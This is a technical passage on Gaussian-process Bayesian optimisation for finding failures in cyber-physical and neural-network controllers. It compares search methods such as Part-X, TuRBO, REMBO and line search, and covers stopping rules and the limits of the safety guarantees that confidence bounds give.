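1. Run 20 inputs and fit a GP.
2. If the model is confident that a region passes or fails throughout, label it. Otherwise cut it into smaller parts.
3. Run 20 more inputs in each undecided part and fit a new GP there.
4. Repeat until the search has used 2,000 runs, with some runs reserved for the regions it has already labelled.

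Part-X took 15 runs on average to find the first failure of the neural network that holds a magnet in the air when the input signals were freely shaped. Random testing took 39 runs, and the competition's Bayesian optimisation entry, which models the whole space, took 367. With only three constant input levels, the Bayesian optimisation entry was fastest, taking 76 runs compared with 146 for Part-X and 277 for random testing.

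Local models can't guide the search where the score is flat. Under one gear requirement, a car that shifts into first gear must stay there for 2.5 seconds. With freely shaped input signals, Part-X and the whole-space search failed in all ten repeats, and random testing succeeded once. With the competition's fixed signal format, all three succeeded every time, and random testing needed only 21 runs on average. Changing the shape of the inputs made a bigger difference than the choice of search method, so it is worth trying first when the scores are flat.

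### Too many search variables

The squared distance between two random points in a box with d variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, averages d/6. With a length-scale of 0.5, the correlation at that distance is 0.51 for two variables, 0.14 for six and 0.000002 for 40. With 40 variables, a run therefore provides almost no information about most of the space, and σ(x) stays near its prior value nearly everywhere.

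The lower confidence bound then favours the edges of the search space, where σ(x) is slightly larger still. With 40 variables there are about a trillion corners, so the search can keep trying new ones indefinitely. In the log, most variables are exactly at their lowest or highest allowed value in run after run.

Whether this matters depends on where the failures are. Ramezani and colleagues used a plain GP search over the whole space of 40 variables to look for a violation of a car's engine-speed limit. It found one after 13 runs on average, because inputs at the corners of the space violate the limit. On three other requirements for the same car, also with 40 variables, the plain search found no violations in 20 repeats of 1,000 runs each.

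#### Random embeddings

REMBO, short for random embedding Bayesian optimisation, searches a space with fewer variables:

1. Choose a small number of new variables, such as ten, and draw a random matrix A with one row per original variable and one column per new one.
2. Fit the GP to the new variables u and find the u with the lowest confidence bound.
3. Convert it to the original variables with x = Au.
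4. Move any variable that falls outside its range to the nearest limit, and run the test.

The method assumes that the score depends on only a few directions in the original space. Step 4 is a weakness because the search ends up at the edges again. For example, if 40 variables range from −1 to 1 and the entries of A are standard normal, about 13 variables already fall outside their range at a distance of 1 from the centre. The tester also has to guess how many new variables to use. Ramezani and colleagues consider this impractical without repeated trials, and the same objection applies to the later embedding methods ALEBO and HeSBO.

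In Ghosh and colleagues' braking test, random embeddings did worse the more they compressed the 100 sensor readings, though still better than random sampling. A likely reason is that the search should raise nearly all the readings together, while a random direction raises about half of them and lowers the rest. When the embedding has more variables, the search can combine directions to raise more readings at once.

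#### Trust regions

TuRBO, the trust-region method mentioned earlier, keeps all the variables but searches only a small box at a time:

1. Run the starting inputs and centre a box on the one with the lowest score.
2. Fit a GP for this region and choose the next input inside the box, for example by LCB.
3. If several runs in a row improve on the lowest score, double the sides of the box, up to a maximum.
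4. If several runs in a row bring no improvement, halve the sides.
5. If the box becomes smaller than a set minimum, discard it and start again with a new one.

In 40 dimensions, two random points in a box with sides of 0.2 have a typical correlation of about 0.59, compared with 0.000002 in the full search space, so each run gives information about the rest of the box. TuRBO with LCB succeeded in every repeat on the three requirements where the plain search found nothing, after 225 to 300 runs on average.

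The drawback of TuRBO is that it rarely tests the limits of the inputs. It needed 87 runs instead of 13 for the engine-speed limit. On the magnet network with 12 variables, TuRBO with LCB rarely succeeded, while the plain search always did. The counterexamples there had at least some inputs at their limits.

#### Longer length-scales

A plain GP can also work in many dimensions if its length-scale grows with the square root of the number of variables. With 40 variables and a length-scale of 2.2, the typical correlation is 0.51, the same as with two variables and a length-scale of 0.5.

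Software may not find a suitable length-scale by itself. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains that if the fit starts from a short length-scale, all correlations are close to zero and a small change to the length-scale has no visible effect on the likelihood. In a test with 1,000 variables, the maximum-likelihood estimate never moved from its starting value. A prior distribution that favours long length-scales prevented this. A fitted length-scale that equals its starting value run after run is worth investigating.

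*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) warns against making length-scales grow even faster, because the model would then treat the function as constant. It found that a modified linear kernel, about the simplest model that isn't constant, performs about as well as the most sophisticated methods. Tang and colleagues conclude from this and other recent work that much of the plain GP's poor reputation in high dimensions comes from how people configure it.

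These results come from optimisation benchmarks, not searches for rare failures, and a search with a very smooth model can miss a narrow failing region. Still, they suggest that Ramezani and colleagues' plain search, which predates most of this work, might have done better with longer length-scales. A tester with 20 or more variables can spend half the budget on TuRBO and half on a plain search with long length-scales, because the two tend to miss different failures.

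### The same failure again and again

Suppose a known failure has a score of −0.4 and the prior mean and standard deviation are both 1. The lower confidence bound in an unexplored region is then 1 − κ. With κ = 1 the bound is 0, which is higher than −0.4, so the search keeps returning to the area around the known failure. With κ = 2 it is −1, so the search moves to unexplored regions without intervention. The search is therefore likely to find the same failure again whenever the lowest known score is below the bound in unexplored regions.

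The search can find the same fault repeatedly. When it does, the counterexamples in the log are less than a length-scale apart, and replaying them in the simulator shows the same chain of events. A tester should group such counterexamples before counting them, so that fifty crashes caused by one late braking decision count as one fault.

The simplest remedy is to raise κ. The tester can also forbid new runs within one length-scale of a known counterexample, but this may miss a second fault in the same area. A less strict option is to add a penalty to the bound near known failures, as Lee and colleagues did for chatbots.

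If the requirement has several parts, the search can drop each part once it finds a violation of that part, then use the remaining runs to find different kinds of failure. The Bayesian optimisation entry in the falsification competition does this, starting with all of a system's requirements and dropping each one once it is violated.

In *BEACON*, Yancosek and Baheri (2024) search one small zone at a time and move to an unexplored part of the space after two zones without a lower score. But they report the share of runs that failed, not the number of distinct failures, so their results don't show whether this rule led to more varied failures.

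### When a method without a GP does better

Ramezani and colleagues compared their GP searches with two methods that fit no model. One alternates between corners of the input space and random inputs. The other, line search, draws random lines through the space and looks for low scores along each. Line search gives priority to extreme input values (Ramezani, 2022, *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*). The team also tested πBO, a GP search that initially favours inputs near the limits and gradually drops this preference.

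The table gives the share of repeats that found a counterexample within 1,000 runs. The last two columns show the magnet network alone.

| Method | 13 easier requirements | 11 hard requirements | Magnet, 12 variables | Magnet, 3 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners and random inputs | 100% | 9% | 100% | 0% |
| Line search | 91% | 65% | 80% | 45% |
| Plain GP search | 97% | 16% | 100% | 35% |
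| πBO | 93% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| TuRBO with LCB | 79% | 80% | 10% | 15% |

The contrast in the first row comes partly from the definition of a hard requirement, which is based on this method's failures. Over all 24 requirements, TuRBO with LCB succeeds in about 79% of repeats, and so does line search. TuRBO does better on hard problems but worse on easy ones.

A tester can get much of both by starting with corners and random inputs. On the easier requirements, this took about 60 runs on average, and it took no more than three on five of them. If these runs find nothing, the GP can still use them all as data.

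The 2026 falsification competition adds newer competing methods. ForeSee searches the parts of a requirement as a tree and uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, to find low scores. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent to cause violations. GLLMPro prompts GPT-5, an OpenAI language model from August 2025, with the requirement and the earlier scores to generate inputs. The table uses the fixed signal format and gives the number of successes in ten repeats, with the average number of runs per success in parentheses.

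| Method | Magnet, 3% error allowed | Magnet, 4% error allowed | Car, speed below 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10 (277) | 4 (358) | 0 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 10 (76) | 0 | 5 (1,132) |
| ForeSee | 10 (127) | 5 (809) | 8 (473) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (158) | 10 (170) | 10 (1) |
| CRLFal | not reported | not reported | 10 (31) |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bayesian optimisation, which had 1,500 runs to cover all of a system's requirements, while most of the other methods had 1,500 for each requirement. Even so, the car example shows a real limitation of the GP, which uses only the numbers that describe the input and the final score. A language model given the words "throttle" and "speed" can propose full throttle on its first attempt, as GLLMPro did in every repeat. The model's training data may also have included this public benchmark, so a tester shouldn't expect the same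 result on an unfamiliar system.

CRLFal learns from how each moment of a run contributed to a violation, whereas the GP uses one number per run. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) also uses the whole run. It learns equations for the system's behaviour, calculates which inputs should cause a violation, and checks them on the real system.

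#### Evolutionary search

CMA-ES draws a group of inputs from a normal distribution, keeps the best ones, and shifts and reshapes the distribution to fit them. It needs many runs but very little computing time between them. BEACON combines this idea with LCB. It takes the best five of 20 runs, builds a box from their mean and standard deviation in each variable, and uses the next 20 runs for an LCB search inside that box.

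On the magnet network with eight variables, an average of 86% of BEACON's runs failed, compared with 78% for a plain GP search. The gap was largest for a learned Mountain Car controller with a budget of 100 runs, at 75% compared with 52%. On a fuel controller with 11 variables, near 15% of each method's runs failed at every budget. We can infer little from these results about how well either method finds rare failures, because failures were common in these tests.

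Yancosek and Baheri also conclude that BEACON needs far fewer runs than CMA-ES, which used between 1,157 and 14,363. But they set no limit on CMA-ES's runs, so these numbers measure how long it ran, not how many runs it needed to find failures. A fair comparison would stop all the methods after the same number of runs.

#### Gradient attacks

When gradients are available and runs take little compute, descent from many starting points is usually the better choice, but it can still miss a failure if the slope leads away from it. One benchmark from Ramezani and colleagues has two variables and fails only near one corner, and the slope leads away from that corner in about 90% of the space. Ten random starts would have about a 65% chance of including one from which descent can reach the failure. The plain GP search found it in every repeat, after 18 runs on average. TuRBO with LCB, which also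 follows local improvements, took 405 runs on average and missed the failure in one of 20 repeats.

### The GP's own computing time

Fitting an exact GP to n runs takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations, and estimating the length-scale may repeat the fit a hundred times. On a computer that does ten billion operations per second, a hundred fits take about 0.03 seconds after 200 runs, 3 seconds after 1,000 and almost an hour after 10,000.

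A tester whose simulator needs five minutes per run can ignore the GP's computing time for thousands of runs. If a run takes one second, the GP becomes slower than the simulator after about 670 runs. By run 1,000, random testing or CMA-ES could do about four runs in the time of one GP-guided run, so the GP's guidance has to be good enough to make up for the difference. In the competition, Part-X spent between 39% and 96% of its time on simulation, depending on the system, and the rest on its own calculations. Logging GP time and simulation time separately shows when the GP has become the slower of the two.

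The tester can delay the slowdown in fitting the GP by re-estimating the length-scale only about every ten runs. In between, with n runs, adding one more to the existing calculation takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³. A shared length-scale also shortens the fit, and Tang and colleagues report that it saves substantial time. For larger searches, TuRBO can fit each GP only to the runs since its last restart, and a sparse GP like BayesWarp's can cover all the runs.

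## When to stop and what the result shows

A search ends when it finds a counterexample, when the budget runs out, or when the Gaussian process's lower confidence bound is above the failure threshold everywhere in the search space. A counterexample is the easiest result to check because the tester can run it again.

### After a counterexample

If the simulator returns the same score every time for the same input, a rerun mainly catches errors in the test setup, such as a crashed simulator that reported a score of zero. If scores are noisy, the tester needs several reruns, because the search has picked out an unusually low score. Suppose 200 conditions all have an average score of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. One run of each would produce four or five scores below zero, and the lowest would be about −0.08. These are false alarms if a failure means a bad average, but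 they are genuine if a single bad run counts, and then only reruns can show how often they happen. The average should exclude the original run, because the tester selected it for being low.

The condition that causes a failure may be impossible even if each variable is within its range, as with an icy road at 30 °C. Rerunning the test on a more accurate simulator, or on the real system if that is safe, shows whether the failure comes from the simulator. It also helps to change the input slightly, because real conditions never repeat exactly. A failure that disappears after a tiny change is less likely to recur than one that persists across a wide range of inputs.

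The record of a failure should include the value of each part of the requirement as well as the combined score. The quadcopter that flew 17 m too high scored only −0.02, because its battery was just below the limit.

### Why the share of failing runs isn't the failure rate

In the truck study, one guided search produced collisions in 94.6% of its episodes, while 2,000 random episodes produced none. The 94.6% rate measures how well the search finds collisions and is a poor estimate of how often the truck would crash in use.

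The runway detector can show how large the difference is. The search covered approach angles from 1 to 7 degrees, while the angles in use are assumed to average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the detector failed at every angle above 5 degrees, it would fail on a third of the search range, and a guided search might spend most of its runs there, but only about one landing in 32,000 would be affected.

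To estimate the failure rate in use, the tester has to weight each condition by how likely it is to occur. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* does this with a GP. In a simple version that needs no new runs, the tester draws many conditions from the distribution expected in use and averages the GP's predicted chance of failure, Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)), over them.

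With few runs, this average mostly reflects the prior. In the worked example, if the four candidates are equally common in use, the estimated failure rate is 16% before any run and 15% after two passing runs. A useful estimate therefore needs runs across the whole space, and a search that stops at its first counterexample doesn't provide them. Covering the space is one of the stated goals of Bayesian safety validation.

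### When the budget runs out

In *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Wang and Wei (2026) point out that a fixed budget does not guarantee the quality of the result. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) call it an important open question what a tester can conclude when a guided search finds no violation.

If 200 independent random runs all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that another run drawn the same way has less than a 1.5% chance of failing. This bound requires no model and no assumption about smoothness. It doesn't apply to guided runs, because they aren't independent draws. For example, a guided search that got stuck may have made 150 of its 200 runs near one passing input.

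A tester who drew every tenth input at random, as suggested earlier, can still use those 20 runs this way. If they all pass, the limit is 14%, which is weak but valid even if the GP is badly wrong.

*Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also describes when to stop as an open question. One rule it lists is to stop once the best result hasn't improved for a set number of runs. This is risky in failure search, because the best result also stops improving when the search is stuck near a passing input.

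A stopping rule based on expected improvement has more justification. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that if every true value lies within b standard deviations of its prediction, no input can beat a target by more than a constant times that input's expected improvement. For b = 2, the constant is about 17. With zero as the target, the expected improvement is the expected depth below zero. If the largest expected improvement is 0.001, no failure can be deeper than 0.017. In the worked example the largest is 0.096, so this limit allows a failure as deep as 1.6.

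Wang, Wang and Wei's own rules stop the GP-UCB search when its result is within ε of the best possible value, with probability at least 1 − δ. If a failure search stopped this way with a lowest score above ε, the tester could conclude, with the same probability, that no failure exists. Ghosh and colleagues prove a similar result in which the number of runs is set in advance. For a requirement with one part, this number equals the limit on misses from the comparison of acquisition rules, with ε in place of the failure depth Δ. With the example values used there, it is about 140 runs if every observed score is more than one prior standard deviation above zero, and about 1,540 if the scores are only known to be more than 0.3 above zero.

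### When the lowest bound is above zero

The lower confidence bound offers a more direct stopping rule. If the lowest bound over the whole input space is above zero, the model predicts, with a margin, that everything passes. Ghosh and colleagues' Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. The tester computes the bound with

κ = ΣBᵢ + 4σₙ√(1 + ln(1/δ) + ΣIᵢ),

where Bᵢ is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of part i of the requirement, and Iᵢ is the information that the runs so far provide about that part. If the lowest combined bound is then above zero, no failure exists anywhere in the searched space, with probability at least 1 − δ.

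The proof has three steps:

1. With this κ, every part lies above its own lower bound at all inputs and in all rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Minimum and maximum preserve this, so the score lies above the combined bound everywhere.
3. The lowest value of the combined bound is above zero, so every score is too.

The argument needs several things to be true:

- The tester fixed the right kernel in advance. The theorem doesn't cover a length-scale fitted to the same runs.
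- Each Bᵢ really is at least as large as the norm it limits.
- The noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation σₙ.
- The inner search found the input with the lowest bound, which neither DIRECT nor gradient descent guarantees in a fixed time.

Even then, the conclusion applies only to the chosen ranges and the simulator. If scores are noisy, it applies only to the average score at each input, so single runs may still fail.

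The first step doesn't depend on how the tester chose the runs, so a tester can search with κ = 1 and use the larger value only for the final check. A small κ makes no sense for that check. With κ = 0.1, the check would already clear all four candidates in the worked example after two runs.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, stress that a probability such as 1 − δ covers only the noise in the data, because the function itself is fixed. If the simulator has no noise, δ disappears and the formula reduces to κ = ΣBᵢ. The conclusion is then certain if the kernel and the norm limits are right, but otherwise has no guarantee.

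### What a bound above zero means at κ = 2

Most testers use a κ of around 2 instead of the theorem's value. A lower bound above zero means μ(x) is more than κσ(x), so if the GP is right, the chance of failure at that input is below Φ(−κ). Φ(−κ) is 16% for κ = 1, 2.3% for κ = 2 and 0.13% for κ = 3.

The chance that some input fails can be much higher than the chance that any particular input fails. If the space contained 50 unrelated regions, each with a 2.3% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 68%. Reducing it to 5% would take a κ of about 3.1. Having 50 such regions is close to a worst case, because the bound is usually near zero in only a few places. But even with the four candidates in the worked example, the chance that at least one fails is about 50%, although none has more than a 24% chance of failing.

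A tester can estimate the overall chance of a failure by drawing many random functions from the GP, as in Thompson sampling, and finding the fraction that fall to zero or below anywhere. This takes no extra test runs, but the result depends on the prior and the kernel.

The lowest bound in the worked example is −1.07 at κ = 2, so nothing is certified after two runs. Suppose the tester adds runs at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and each returns exactly its predicted score. The lowest bound over the range from 0 to 1 then rises to about 0.15, and every input appears safe.

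Since there is no noise, the theorem supports this conclusion only if the function's norm is at most 2. A function with a norm of 4.0 can pass through all six scores and still drop to zero at x = 0.5, so the tester has to know from something other than these runs that the score doesn't change that abruptly.

The number of runs needed is another obstacle. A grid with six evenly spaced values for each of six variables has 46,656 points. A GP may need far fewer runs when the length-scale is long, but a tester with 200 runs and six variables will often end the search with the lowest bound still below zero.

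### How often guessed bounds fail

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe tested a version of the theoretical bound that uses the information gained from the actual runs instead of the maximum possible information gain. They generated 50 functions and, for each, 10,000 noisy data sets of 50 runs. With the right kernel and norm, κ was between about 4.2 and 5.0, and the interval contained the whole function for every data set.

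They then generated functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and fitted a GP with one of 0.5. The interval failed more often than allowed for two of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1, and for 13 at δ = 0.0001. These failures appeared with one way of generating the functions but not with another common one, so a few reassuring tests on artificial functions are weak evidence that a bound is reliable.

A length-scale that is too short is safer than one that is too long. Fiedler and colleagues state that the bound still holds unchanged, but this seems too strong, because the same function can have a larger norm under a shorter length-scale. For the squared exponential kernel, the norm can grow by a factor of up to rᵈᐟ², where r is the ratio of the two length-scales and d is the number of variables. With six variables and half the true length-scale, the norm limit might have to be eight times as large to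 be safe.

They also derived a bound that allows for a wrong kernel. Its intervals contained every function but were about 95 wide on average. A function with a norm of 2, as in their plotted example, stays between −2 and 2, so intervals this wide couldn't certify anything.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested the common choice of κ = 2 with the right kernel. For 100 functions with a norm of 10, the interval missed part of the function in 27% of data sets on average, though the rate varied widely between functions. According to the paper, the inputs came from the range 0 to 1 but the interval was checked from −2 to 2, so many of the misses may have occurred where there were no data. A tester who relies on a bound in unexplored regions has the same problem.

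The paper also tested SafeOpt, a method that searches for good settings while trying only those it considers safe. SafeOpt uses a lower confidence bound to decide what is safe, as a tester does when certifying a network. The table shows how many of 10,000 searches on one function tried an unsafe setting.

| How the bound was set | Searches with an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| κ = 2 | 2,862 |
| Theoretical κ, norm assumed to be a quarter of its true value | 1,338 |
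| Theoretical κ, true norm | 0 |

The theoretical κ in the last two rows used δ = 0.01, which allows about 100 such searches. The theory therefore works when its inputs are right, but a wrong norm makes the stated probability meaningless. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that engineers currently have no way to derive a reliable limit on the norm from what they know about a system. Choosing a very large limit doesn't solve the problem, because it makes κ so large that the lowest bound stays below zero.

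### Proposed repairs

Some repairs estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the search. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting search. Such guarantees still need assumptions beyond the data from the runs.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe replace the norm with a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the score can change. Their method, LoSBO, uses the GP only to choose inputs and bases safety on L and a limit E on the size of the noise. In failure search, a run with score y would rule out failures at every input within a distance of (y − E)/L. If L and E are right, this holds with certainty for any kernel or κ.

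For the driving controller, suppose L = 2 and there is no noise. The score of 0.6 at x = 0.2 clears everything within 0.3, and the score of 0.3 at x = 0.6 clears everything within 0.15, so the two runs clear the range from 0 to 0.75. With six variables, a radius of 0.3 covers at most 0.4% of a box with sides of 1, so clearing the box would take more than 265 such runs even if the cleared regions never overlapped.

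A slope limit L is easier to interpret than a norm, and it can sometimes be derived from physical knowledge. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* notes that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm. L may be very large if the network changes its decision abruptly, and no finite L exists if the score jumps.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeoRobust, which looks for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling of an image that most reduces a classifier's margin. GeoRobust uses a version of DIRECT without a GP, and it estimates L as the steepest slope seen so far. It takes the cell with the lowest margin, multiplies the estimate by the distance to the cell's corner, and subtracts the product from that margin. If the result is above zero, it counts the image as verified.

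The steepest slope between tested points can't exceed the true limit and will usually fall short of it. The lower bound also depends on the chosen cell containing the true minimum. GeoRobust's results are therefore estimates. In five tests with one variable, its share of verified images still matched a fine grid search exactly. With all four variables, ResNet50 classified 54% of the test images correctly under the worst change that the search found, but GeoRobust verified only 31%. For the difference, 23% of the images, it found neither a failure nor a lower bound above zero. Resolving such cases can be slow, since halving the remaining error with four variables can take 16 times as many iterations.

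### From the simulator to the real system

A simulator's result applies to the real system only if the two behave alike. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (Akella, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) accounts for the difference by requiring a margin in the simulated score. Suppose the score changes by at most L times any change in the system's behaviour, and the real behaviour stays within ε of the simulated behaviour with probability at least 1 − λ. If the worst simulated score is at least Lε, the real system passes with probability at least 1 − λ under every condition tested for.

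They applied this to a controller for a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot that must not tilt by 0.7 radians or more. The search varied two destinations and the time of the switch between them, five variables in all. It used expected improvement and ran for 300 iterations, but the lowest score had settled at 0.225 by about iteration 125. From 300 pairs of simulated and real runs, they estimated that the gap stays within 0.125 in 95% of cases. Since L is 1 and 0.225 is more than 0.125, they concluded that the real robot passes with at least 95% probability.

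Akella and colleagues assume that the worst score, 0.225, is the true minimum because the search had settled there. This is the weak point, since a narrow region with a score below 0.125 would invalidate the conclusion. The printed formula for the gap is also a problem because it squares the tilt error without taking a square root. If they computed the gap that way, 0.125 corresponds to an error of 0.35 radians, which is more than the margin of 0.225. If the square root is missing only in print, the calculation stands.

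They also ran the worst condition seven times on the real robot, which passed every time. At 95% confidence, seven passes rule out only failure rates above about 35% for that condition. *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) extends the approach by using Bayesian optimisation to bound both the gap and the worst score, each to within a set tolerance and with a minimum probability.

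### Estimating how much of the space fails

Part-X, which fits separate GPs to parts of the input space, estimates the share of that space that fails and the probability that a failure exists, rather than trying to show that no failure exists. It classifies a region as passing if the lower confidence bound is above zero everywhere in it, and as failing if the upper bound is below zero everywhere in it.

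Part-X also keeps testing regions it has already labelled, with more runs where its model gives a higher chance of failure, and withdraws a label if new scores contradict it. Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on the total volume of wrongly labelled regions, a guarantee that the plain search lacks.

Some of the earlier objections still apply to Part-X. Each bound uses the chance of failure at a single input, so a region's label has the same weakness as a lowest bound above zero at κ = 2. Part-X also estimates the lowest bound from randomly drawn inputs, which can miss the true minimum and make a region look safer than it is. The share of the space that fails equals the failure rate in use only if all conditions in the space are equally likely.

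Part-X can analyse runs from any other search without adding new ones, so a tester could pass it the log of a finished LCB search to see which regions remain undecided. In the journal version of the paper, Pedrielli, Khandait and colleagues suggest adding tests until the estimated probability of an undiscovered failure is low enough. After a small number of runs, much of the space may still be undecided, and the tester should report those regions as untested rather than safe.
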